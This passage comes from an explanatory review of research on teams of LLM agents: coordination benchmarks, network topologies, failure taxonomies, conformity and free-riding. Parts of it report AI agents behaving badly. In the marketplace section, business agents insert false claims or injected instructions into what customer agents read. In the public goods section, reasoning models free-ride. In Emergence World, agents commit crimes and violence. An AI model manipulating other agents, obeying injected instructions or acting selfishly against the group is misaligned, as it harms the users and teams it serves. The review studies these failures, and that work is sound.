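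A coordinator reduces the total reading only if it condenses the reports it receives. With 100 agents, it reads 99 reports and sends 99 replies. If every reply contained all the other agents' reports in full, each agent would still read 99 reports, and the total would be 9,900 again. Condensing is harmless if the team only needs the largest number anyone found, but a summary of 99 situation reports will probably leave out something that somebody needed. The whole team also depends on the coordinator reading 99 reports correctly.

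### Silo-Bench: each agent holds part of the data

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents can solve a computing task when each holds an equal share of the data. No agent could work out the answer from its own share alone, and every agent had to submit a correct answer.

The 30 tasks fall into three groups of ten. In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can process its own data and pass on a short result. In neighbour tasks, such as calculating running totals along a sequence, each agent depends mainly on the agents next to it. In global tasks, such as sorting the whole data set, any agent's answer may depend on data from every agent.

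Agents used one of three protocols: direct messages to chosen recipients, broadcasts to the whole team, or a shared file system where they could read and write files. If two agents wrote to the same file, the later version replaced the earlier one. All agents acted at once in each round, and anything they sent arrived in the next round. Runs could last up to 100 rounds.

Liu and colleagues tried every combination of six team sizes, three protocols and three open models from 2025 on all 30 tasks, for a total of 1,620 runs. They ran each combination only once per task, so small differences may be due to chance. The table shows the average share of agents that submitted the correct answer.

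| Agents | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.2% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 48.5% | 28.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 39.9% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 33.6% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| 50 | 19.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

Task type mattered as much as team size. DeepSeek averaged 62% on aggregation tasks, 35% on neighbour tasks and 12% on global tasks. With 50 or more agents, its average on global tasks was zero.

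Larger teams also had more data to process, because each agent's share stayed the same size. To separate the effect of data volume from that of coordination, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent. On aggregation tasks, GPT-OSS succeeded 97% of the time with a two-agent team's data, but 20% with a hundred-agent team's data. Much of the decline in the table would therefore have happened even if the agents hadn't needed to coordinate.

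Teams still did worse than the single agent at every size. On global tasks with 50 agents' data, the single agent succeeded 27% of the time and the team never did. The size of the gap is less certain because the published figures conflict. GPT-OSS teams of two average 62% in this comparison but 34% in the main results. If the lower figure is right, the gap is larger than Liu and colleagues calculate.

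The results by protocol differ from model to model.

| Protocol | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 38.9% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Broadcast | 40.4% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| Shared file system | 31.5% | 16.0% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the shared file system does worst in most cases, but in these averages it does worst only for DeepSeek, while the other two models do worst with broadcasting. The effect of broadcasting differs most between models on aggregation tasks, where switching to it from direct messages raised DeepSeek's success rate from 63% to 70% and lowered Qwen3's from 28% to 9%.

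Liu and colleagues count only the tokens that agents write. By that measure, GPT-OSS used 149 tokens per round with broadcasting and 580 with direct messages. This comparison makes broadcasting look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the tokens that agents have to read, and broadcasting uses many of those.

### Sharing information and combining it

A team can fail because an agent never receives the information it needs, or because the agent receives it and draws the wrong conclusion. A better way of exchanging messages may solve the first problem, but it won't stop an agent from making arithmetic mistakes.

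Liu and colleagues argue that the agents mostly fail to combine information they already have. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek had a partial score of 88% on aggregation tasks but a success rate of 62%. They infer from this gap that the agents collectively held nearly all the information they needed.

This doesn't follow from the definition of the partial score, which in aggregation tasks is the share of agents whose answers fall within a set distance of the correct one. If 100 agents add up their numbers and one misses a single report, its total may be only about 1% too low and count as nearly right, even though the error came from missing information.

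Records of what agents received are better evidence. Liu and colleagues used a set of rules to label failures, and two people checked a sample of the runs.

| What happened | Share of classified runs | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submitted before hearing from enough others | 37.2% | Sharing |
| Agents submitted different answers | 29.9% | Either |
| An agent had all the data but submitted a wrong answer | 28.6% | Combining |

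A run can have several of these labels. The percentages are shares of all runs, 50.8% of which succeeded. If only failed runs received the labels, about three-quarters of the failures involved an early submission and almost three-fifths involved a wrong answer from complete data. Both problems are therefore common, and the evidence doesn't support treating wrong answers from complete data as the main cause of failure.

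In one run, an agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. Submitting early can also harm the rest of the team, because an agent that has submitted takes no further part and cannot give its data to agents that still need it.

Liu and colleagues also added a round in which agents discussed their strategy before exchanging data. With DeepSeek and direct messages, success rose from 40% to 47% on neighbour tasks and from 12% to 18% on global tasks. These gains are modest but larger than the difference between direct messages and broadcasting for the same model.

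Some teams developed a leader without being told to. Liu and colleagues count an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On global tasks, the success rate was 0% in runs with a leader and 33% in runs without one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the leader received more data than it could handle, which fits the message count above. But the agents chose whether to rely on a leader, and they may have done so mainly in large teams, which rarely solved global tasks anyway. To find out whether leaders cause failures, researchers would have to impose one in some runs and prevent one in others.

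### Changing who can talk to whom

AgentsNet, a 2025 benchmark by Grötschla and colleagues, has five tasks in which each agent can message only its direct neighbours in a network.

| Task | What the agents must achieve |
|---|---|
| Colouring | Neighbours choose different colours |
| Matching | Agents pair up with neighbours, and both members of a pair agree |
| Vertex cover | The team selects as few agents as possible, with at least one at an end of every link |
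| Leader election | Exactly one agent becomes leader |
| Consensus | All agents settle on the same value |

Orogat and colleagues ran these tasks with 4 to 100 agents and compared six network topologies. Three were a chain, a hierarchy and a full network, in which every agent can message every other agent. The other three were a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few are long shortcuts; a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many links and most have few; and a Delaunay network, which links agents that are close to one another on a plane.

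Colouring worked in all kinds of sparse network, since agents only need to know what their neighbours have chosen. With 100 agents, the success rate was 98% in the small-world network, 97% in the scale-free network and 81% in the Delaunay network. Agents reached consensus consistently only in the full network. In sparse networks, they formed separate clusters that never merged.

However, the topologies also differed in how long the agents had. Orogat and colleagues based the maximum number of rounds on the formula

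T = 2D + 1

where D is the diameter of the network, the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart. In a full network D is 1, so the agents get three rounds. In a chain of 16 agents D is 15, so they get 31. Orogat and colleagues report that the full network reached consensus in three rounds at every size, but three was also the limit.

In matching with 50 agents, the success rate was 24% in the full network and 68% in the scale-free network. Some of the full network's failures may be due to its limit of three rounds, compared with 11 for the scale-free network. Agents in the full network also had far more possible partners, which could make agreement harder. A fairer test would give both networks the same number of rounds.

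The same difference affects token use. With 100 agents, a consensus run used 2.6 million tokens in the full network, 5.7 million in the scale-free network and 18.3 million in the Delaunay network. Although the full network has the most links, it used the fewest tokens because it finished after three rounds. Counting the messages in one round, as in the example above, can therefore rank protocols incorrectly if one needs many more rounds than another.

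Orogat and colleagues recommend choosing a topology according to whether a task needs local or global information, and the results for colouring and consensus support this. For leader election, they recommend connecting all or nearly all agents to each other, but in their experiment, fully connected agents elected a leader only when there were very few of them. To elect a leader, agents with similar instructions need a way to single out one of themselves, which spreading information alone does not provide.

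### Chains of command

The messages that agents can send depend on topology and, in many organisations, on rank. *Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) simulates a Mars base with 93 LLM agents in seven layers of command. Of these, 71 play human roles, such as commander or geologist, and 22 control equipment.

Under the strict protocol, messages can travel only along the chain of command, and software forwards any other message through the operations or command level. A second protocol adds approved shortcuts, which let geologists, for example, message the AI team directly. Wang also varied whether the commander always leads or the leader depends on the situation. In the second case, a geologist or biologist leads a science expedition. Each combination ran 20 times. The table gives the average time in seconds for three of the 13 scenarios.

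| Scenario | Strict chain, commander leads | Strict chain, leader depends on situation | Shortcuts, leader depends on situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science expedition | 61.2 | 56.0 | 29.8 |
| Spacewalk with a radio blackout | 58.3 | 52.9 | 41.8 |
| Daily operations | 232.4 | 188.3 | 191.9 |

Wang's main figures compare the first and last columns, which differ in both routing and leadership. The middle column helps separate the effects of these two changes. On the science expedition, the shortcuts account for most of the time saved. In daily operations, the whole saving seems to come from the change of leader, although the 188.3-second figure comes from separate runs Wang made to test backup controllers.

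Shortcuts didn't always help. Planning for a dust storm took 45.9 seconds under the strict chain and 50.8 with shortcuts. Emergency response hardly changed, probably because most of its messages go through the commander or the operations level anyway.

A faster run may not produce a better plan. Wang counts three kinds of failure: equipment that nobody can control, recorded breaches of safety rules, and missing parts of the required plan. The software that checks plans looks for things like required sections, so a bad plan could pass.

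Time and failures need separate figures because voting can improve one while worsening the other. When agents voted on proposals in the emergency scenario, average failures per run fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but the run took 14 seconds longer. In daily operations, voting saved eight seconds, but failures rose from 0.05 to 0.30. Wang combines the measures in an index that gives time a weight of 40% and failures 25%, though someone who has to live on the base would probably choose different weights.

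Backup controllers had a more consistent effect. Each piece of equipment has a main controller and at least one backup, and software can switch between them. If each of two controllers is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the other, both are unavailable 1% of the time. In the daily operations scenario, switching to backups reduced average failures from 0.50 to 0.12 and saved 36 seconds. Failures and time also fell in most other scenarios.

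### Five ways to reach one forecast

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov applied their method to 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They used only Claude Opus 4.6, with web search turned off, and chose events whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended.

Forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

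| Protocol | How it works | Average Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent answers | Three agents answer separately and software combines the results | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Planner and specialists | A planner divides up the question and combines the answers | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
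| Debate | Three agents read one another's answers and revise their own | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Forced agreement | Three agents continue until their estimates nearly match or the rounds run out | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

No difference in accuracy between protocols remains statistically significant after correction for ten comparisons. The differences in cost are much clearer. The pipeline cost more than three times as much as independent answers for an improvement of 0.006, which may be due to chance. No protocol did better than the market's prices, which scored 0.152. The experiment also didn't test a single agent answering alone, so we can't judge from it whether any of these teams was worth using.

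Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also wanted to know how each protocol goes wrong, so they split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for every protocol. Calibration error is high if, for example, events the agents give a 70% chance happen only half the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. For forced agreement, uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution is 0.249 + 0.026 − 0.094 = 0.181.

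The researchers made a prediction about each protocol before the experiment. They report in their summary that three of the five came true, but their detailed results list two as confirmed, two as partly confirmed and one as wrong. They had expected the planner to improve calibration, but its calibration error was the second highest.

Forced agreement had the lowest resolution, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted, and they attribute this to agents giving up useful differences of opinion. But forced agreement used about as many tokens as three independent answers, which suggests that the agents usually agreed after their first answers and had little to give up. The token records need checking, however, because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that no run reached a safety stop at 12,000 tokens per question, yet every protocol averaged more than 15,000.

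### Do the results hold for other models?

Among these comparisons, only Silo-Bench tested more than one model. All three of its models did worse in larger teams and on tasks with more complex communication, but the best protocol was not the same for every model. The topology, Mars and forecasting experiments each used a single model or service, so their protocol rankings may change with a different one.

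Orogat and colleagues tested a related rule, used by some agent platforms, that requires a model to write a plan in a fixed format before it starts work. They tested ten models as single agents, but a team protocol can impose the same requirement on messages. Qwen-7B, a small model, solved 13.0% of a set of school mathematics problems without a plan, 28.7% when it could write the plan freely, and 3.4% with the required format. It broke the required format on 84.7% of the problems, so the software couldn't read its plan.

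A plan can do harm even without causing bad formatting. GPT-4.1 always kept to the format, but its score fell from 94.2% without a plan to 80.7% with one. The score of Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, barely changed, from 97.7% to 97.1%, but the plan made each run take about 15 times as long.

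## Failures that appear when many AI agents interact

A success rate shows how often a team of agents fails but not why. To find the reasons, researchers read traces and label what went wrong, or they build a simulation in which they vary one suspected cause. As in the comparisons of protocols, no people take part in the experiments below.

### Labelling what went wrong

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 ways teams of LLM agents fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) develops the taxonomy from 150 traces, then uses it to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building such teams.

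| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from the task, departs from its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores what another agent said or acts against its own reasoning |
| Checking the result | The team stops too early, checks too little or checks wrongly |

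About a third of the failures belong to the second group. Many of the others, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, can also happen when an agent works alone, so a MAST label doesn't show whether teamwork caused the failure.

To write the definitions, experts described the failures they found in the 150 traces. Several of them then labelled the same traces separately, and Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

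κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The experts' labels had a kappa of 0.88, which measures how much they agreed beyond what guessing would produce. For example, two people who agree on 94% of their labels and would agree on 50% by guessing have a kappa of 0.44/0.50, or 0.88. Reading all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled them. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

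Other attempts at labelling have gone less well. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had confirmed the facts they relied on, and the experts' agreement was only 0.398, measured by a multi-rater kappa. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models disagreed about the causes of failures even when they had the same inputs and definitions. Automatic labels are probably good enough to show that one kind of failure is much more common than another, but a single label is weak evidence about why a particular run failed.

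A failure mode can also be common without doing much harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs with newer models and compared successful runs with failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in well over half of the successful runs and well over half of the failed ones. Incorrect checks, by contrast, occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. This gap doesn't prove that incorrect checks cause failure, because a task that is hard to solve may also be hard to check.

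Cemri and colleagues tested whether unclear roles and weak checking caused failures in ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added check of the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6 points. Both problems had therefore caused some of the failures, though many runs still failed.

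MAST is also based on teams whose agents shared a workspace and a program that directed them, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. When each agent has a different owner and keeps its own records, the agents have no shared conversation to lose or restart. They fail in other ways, such as never discovering that one member of the team could have done the job.

### Consensus without reasons

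In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents a choice with no right answer. Half the agents started with the label "k" and half with "z". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current label and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and were not instructed to agree.

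The average opinion of the group is

m = (number with k − number with z) / N

where N is the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone has k, −1 if everyone has z, and 0 if the group is evenly divided. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing k approximately follows

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. The same equation describes how atoms line up with one another in a simple model of a magnet.

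Suppose 30 of 50 agents currently have k, so that m is 0.2. With β = 0.8, the next agent chooses k with a probability of 58%. That is less than the 60% who already have it, so the lead tends to shrink. With β = 1.5, the probability is 65% and the lead tends to grow. It stops growing when the probability of choosing k equals the share of agents who already have it, which happens when

m = tanh(βm)

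For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a small lead can grow only if β is greater than 1. If β is less than 1, the only solution is m = 0 and no majority lasts. If β is 1.5, the solution is about 0.86 in favour of one label or the other, so 93% of the agents share a label. Which label wins depends on which happened to get ahead first.

A stable majority of 93% still leaves some agents dissenting, because an agent with β = 1.5 chooses z about 5% of the time even when everyone else has k. That means about one dissenter at any moment in a group of 20, and nearly 50 in a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues show that a group of N agents can be expected to agree fully only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is 1.5 for 20 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

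In 20 simulations per model with groups of 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement every time, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

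The evidence that individual agents follow the majority is strong, because De Marzo and colleagues measured how the same model responded to different majorities. They swapped the two labels at random to cancel any preference for a letter, and rewording the question hardly affected the most capable models. Performance on a simple counting task also didn't drop much with longer lists, so misreading the list probably doesn't explain why β falls in large groups. The evidence about the largest groups is thinner, for example because the time GPT-4 Turbo needed to reach agreement with 1,000 agents comes from a single run. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model obeyed the same law, but in the preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception because it sometimes went against small majorities.

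Agreement did no harm in this game because both labels were equally good. ScienceAlert gives an example in which it would do harm, where agents writing software together keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because it gave the agents no evidence that could outweigh the majority. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and the measured values of β may not hold for their successors.

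### One shared error or two camps

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave agents from Harvard and NTT Research's simulation a question with a right answer. The software picks one of 28 national flags and shows each agent a random piece covering a sixteenth of it. Agents then talk in pairs. The speaker names a country and gives a reason in one sentence, and the listener remembers the last eight messages it received. Some pieces identify the flag and others fit several countries, so an agent has to decide how much to trust the others.

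In the main experiment, all agents ran on GPT-4o, with about 40 runs for each group size. The shares below are ranges because Pavlova and Tanaka tried several definitions of "consensus" and "camp".

| Agents | Consensus on the right country | Consensus on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
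| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Small groups often agreed on a wrong country, while large ones usually split between the right country and a similar one. The effect of group size on accuracy was less clear. The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16, but groups of four agreed on the right country equally often, and the gap between 16 and 128 agents amounts to only about five runs. These results don't show that 16 is a good general size for a team.

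In one example, the flag was France's and the rival was Peru's, which has red and white stripes but no blue. Suppose 10% of pieces convince an agent that the flag is French, 5% convince it that the flag is Peruvian, and the rest leave it unsure. These invented figures illustrate how group size changes the evidence a group holds.

| Convinced agents in the group | 4 agents | 16 agents | 64 agents |
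|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Only for France | 29% | 37% | 4% |
| Only for Peru | 13% | 11% | 0% |
| For both | 5% | 45% | 96% |

If none of the agents is convinced, they copy one another and may settle on any country, as in the game with two labels. If all the convinced agents favour France, they can gradually win over the rest. But if there are convinced agents on both sides, neither side gives way, and each keeps winning over undecided agents.

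Pavlova and Tanaka built a mathematical model on this reasoning. It reproduces the change from shared errors to camps, but it doesn't produce a best group size when the mix of evidence stays fixed. It produces one, 32 agents, only when they average over the evidence that groups held in the experiment.

They also tested the cause by changing what one agent saw. In an eight-agent game using the German flag, they gave one agent a more informative piece of the flag and kept the order of conversations the same. The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 100% in that game, and by an average of about 40 percentage points over ten runs. Replacing the same proportion of pieces helped less in groups of 128, where the gain was about 17 points.

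To predict which agent would make the most difference, they multiplied the improvement in its evidence by a measure of how early its messages could reach the others. The agent with the highest score had the largest effect, but the ranking was less reliable for lower-scoring agents. One agent with a low score raised accuracy by 50 points, while another with twice that score raised it by only 13. Each result comes from a single game.

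Following others sometimes helps in this game. When every agent could see all the others' answers, instructions to give those answers more weight raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. In conversations between pairs, accuracy was highest when agents gave others' answers somewhat more weight than their own evidence, and it fell when the instructions increased that weight further. Models also differed in how easily they gave up good evidence. When a piece matched only one flag, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept to the right answer even if their memory was full of a wrong answer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned the right one.

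Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split can be less dangerous than a shared error because part of the group still holds the right answer, though this helps only if someone can tell which part. They tested a manager that saw no piece of the flag and had to decide from eight agents' reports. It was right in 57% of runs with GPT-5.4 and about 48% with GPT-4o. They compare the game with the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, when a false belief about how a test was scored spread among OpenAI's agents. However, they warn against drawing conclusions about real systems from the game.

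### Free-riding

Agents in the flag game all want the same thing. In a public goods game, the standard social dilemma for groups, each has a reason to let the others pay. Every player receives e tokens and puts some of them into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by α and divides it equally, so player i receives

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + … + c_N)/N

where cᵢ is the player's own contribution. With ten players and a multiplier of 3, each token in the pot pays the group 3 tokens but returns only 0.3 to the player who put it in. If everyone starts with 20 tokens, one player's payoffs are as follows.

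| | The other nine contribute everything | The other nine contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute 20** | 60 | 6 |
| **Contribute nothing** | 74 | 20 |

As with the two delivery firms, contributing nothing earns more in both columns, but if everyone does it, each ends up with 20 tokens when they could have had 60.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven LLM agents play 15 rounds of a game in which contributions were multiplied by 1.6. At the start of each round, each agent joined one of two subgroups, only one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The agents couldn't send messages, and their instructions gave the rules but no goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens.

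| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 5 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All of them contributed less on average than the other four models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation. Their paper's title makes the stronger claim that reasoning models become free riders. That fits o1-mini, whose contributions eventually fell to zero, but not o3-mini at medium effort, which never free-rode in five runs. The high free-riding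 rates for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from one run, which counts as a single observation even though it contains 105 decisions.

It is also unclear whether reasoning is the cause, because the models' training differs in many other ways. The closest thing to a direct test is o3-mini, which played at three levels of reasoning effort and contributed more on average as effort increased. The agents' explanations do fit the theory. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, whereas more cooperative agents mentioned the good of the group. But these are the models' own accounts, and another model categorised them.

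The choice between the two groups complicates the comparison further, because an agent shares its pot only with the members of its own group. If all seven agents join the same group, each token returns 0.23 to its contributor. In a group of two it returns 0.80, and for an agent on its own it returns 1.60, so that agent should contribute everything. The o1-mini agents chose the group with rewards and punishments only 28% of the time, while the Llama agents almost always did. The two sets of agents therefore often faced different incentives because of their own choices.

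When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's settings and story for Llama and o1-mini, the contrast between the two models remained. A better test of the cause would use one model with its reasoning switched on and off, in groups it couldn't choose. An agent without a stated goal may reasonably treat the game as a request to earn as much as possible, so a clear instruction to maximise the group's total might remove much of the free-riding. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study.

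### Overload and manipulation in a market

In a market, agents must also find suitable partners and judge their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which 100 customer agents can deal with 300 business agents. A customer agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has free parking. It can search, send messages, receive offers and pay. Because the researchers invented all the customers and businesses, they know what each customer wants and can calculate how close the purchases come to the best possible result.

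The best models came close to that result, but only under ideal search conditions. Performance dropped sharply as the market grew. Because the same models did well with ideal search, much of the loss seems to come from difficulty finding and comparing businesses, and less from failing to recognise a good offer. Liu and colleagues suspected a similar overload in teams that sent most of their messages to one leader.

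All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The bias itself may not depend on interaction, since a single customer agent would probably show it with a few scripted businesses, but its effect on the market does. If most sales go to the fastest businesses, they have little reason to improve their offers, and even customers who would prefer to wait get worse ones. A marketplace could collect offers until a deadline and present them in random order. This would also show whether the order of arrival causes the bias or fast businesses differ in some other way.

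Customer agents are open to manipulation because they read text written by businesses that want their users' money. A business agent can include false claims or try to slip in instructions, and the customer's language model receives them in the same input as its user's request. Bansal and colleagues report vulnerabilities across the models they tested, which were from 2025. Attacks and defences have both changed since, but the conflict of interest remains. It distinguishes this failure from the errors in the flag game, where no agent gained from misleading another.

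### Problems that take days to appear

The experiments so far end after a limited number of messages or rounds. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that many important failures take longer to appear, because small errors build up in agents' memories and affect the agents around them. Their simulation ran for 15 days in real time. Agents lived in a town with more than 40 locations and had over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. For example, they could vote only in the town hall, where a proposal passed with 70% approval and could permanently change the rules or remove an agent. Agents also had to maintain their energy supply.

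Akkil and colleagues compared five such worlds, four that each used a single model and one that mixed the models. The Hungarian news site Origo summarised the outcomes.

| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No crimes and a stable society, but hardly any dissent in votes |
| GPT-5 mini | Two crimes, but all agents died within seven days because they neglected their own survival |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Several hundred crimes, and at one point a shared hallucination |
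| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rapidly increasing violence and collapse after four days |

The paper describes only one world for each condition, so these differences could be due to chance. If every world had a 50% chance of collapsing, whichever model it used, four worlds would all have the same outcome only one time in eight, and researchers would usually see a difference between models where none existed. Counting hundreds of crimes in one world doesn't solve this problem, because the first few may have provoked the rest. Some of the differences are probably real, given how large they are, but ranking the models would require several worlds for each.

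If small differences grow over time, as the platform's makers theorize, two worlds with the same model could also end up far apart, which makes repeated runs more important. Access to live news and the internet adds another source of variation, though researchers can switch it off.

Akkil and colleagues also found that agents behaved differently in the mixed world. Claude's agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but committed a few violent acts alongside other models' agents. They may have picked up this behaviour from their neighbours, or they may have been defending themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace one agent at a time in an otherwise identical world, or keep the same neighbours but prevent them from acting violently. GPT-5 mini's failure may not involve interaction at all. Researchers could test this by running a single agent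 in an empty town to see whether it also fails to look after itself there.

In autumn 2026, researchers from Y Combinator and Olam Labs tested a more recent model, giving 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, zombies killed many of the agents on the first night. The colony survived but did not thrive, and it dropped many of its ambitious plans. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat.

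Giving one agent sole control of a shared resource can prevent conflicts, such as the overwritten files in Silo-Bench. Here the agreement took up far more time than any conflict over the bone meal could have. However, the episode used only 44 minutes of work out of the colony's 150 hours, or about 0.5%. Such episodes would explain the colony's poor results only if they took up much of the agents' time, and the report doesn't give the total time spent on appointments. Zombies may have done more damage than the appointments did. The report also doesn't give the number of colonies or compare this one with a smaller group.

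The same researchers had teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agents play against each other in Mindustry, a strategy game, and the GPT team won six of seven games. The researchers attribute this to the GPT team's hive-like organisation. Claude's team had a leader and made decisions more democratically. If the teams were equally good, one of them would still win at least six of seven games 12.5% of the time. The teams differed in model as well as organisation, so even a clearer result wouldn't show that the hive was the better structure. Testing that would require each model to play with each structure.

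### Which causes researchers have tested

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the suspected cause and kept the rest of the simulation the same. Newer models have replaced all the models in the table except those tested in Minecraft, so the mechanisms are more likely than the exact numbers to hold for current models.

| Failure | What researchers changed | What they only observed |
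|---|---|---|
| Unclear roles and weak checking in ChatDev | Role descriptions and the final check | How often most other MAST failures occur |
| Conformity | The majority that an agent sees | Harm from a bad consensus, which the game couldn't produce |
| Shared errors and camps | The evidence that agents receive | Splits in real systems |
| Free-riding | The game's settings and story, and o3-mini's reasoning effort | The link between reasoning and free-riding across models |
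| Poor purchases in a market | The quality of search | The effect of favouring first offers on how businesses behave |
| Collapse in Emergence World | The model, with one world for each | Why a society collapsed |
| Bureaucracy in Minecraft | Nothing | Everything reported about the colony |

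## What changes when people take part

The agents in the last two sections dealt only with other agents. People are slower and less predictable, and they bring habits from outside the simulation. Most of the experiments below pair one person with one agent trained by reinforcement learning, so their results may not apply to LLM agents or to larger teams.

### Conventions that only copies share

Suppose an agent learns to get through the corridor by practising with a copy of itself. At first both choose sides at random. If they both keep left slightly more often than they both keep right, keeping left earns more reward, so they do it more, until they always do. The agent succeeds every time with its copy, but it has never needed to check which side its partner is taking. When a person keeps right, the agent still keeps left and blocks the way.

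Researchers measure this weakness by comparing an agent's results with copies of itself (self-play) to its results with partners it has not met (cross-play). In this example, which uses invented figures, three agents, A, B and C, learn separately to cook in a kitchen where everyone walks in a circle around a counter. A and C have learned to walk clockwise and B anticlockwise. Each cell gives the number of dishes a pair delivers in one game.

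| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| **B** | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| **C** | 8 | 2 | 11 |

The average self-play score is (10 + 9 + 11)/3 = 10 dishes. The average cross-play score for the three pairs of different agents is (2 + 8 + 2)/3 = 4 dishes. The gap is 6 dishes, or 60% of the self-play score, even though each agent is as skilled as before.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be misleading. If a researcher had trained only A and C, the self-play average would be 10.5 and the cross-play score 8, a gap of only 2.5. But a person who walks anticlockwise might do as badly with either of them as B does. Good cross-play results show that agents can handle one another's habits, but people's habits may differ from the agents'.

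Self-play has nevertheless produced agents that do very well against human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that competition hides the problem, because an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In the paper's competitive example, an agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent chooses badly. In the cooperative example, the agent aims for 8 points, which requires its partner to make the best move, but the partner makes a different move and both get 1.

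### The Overcooked experiments

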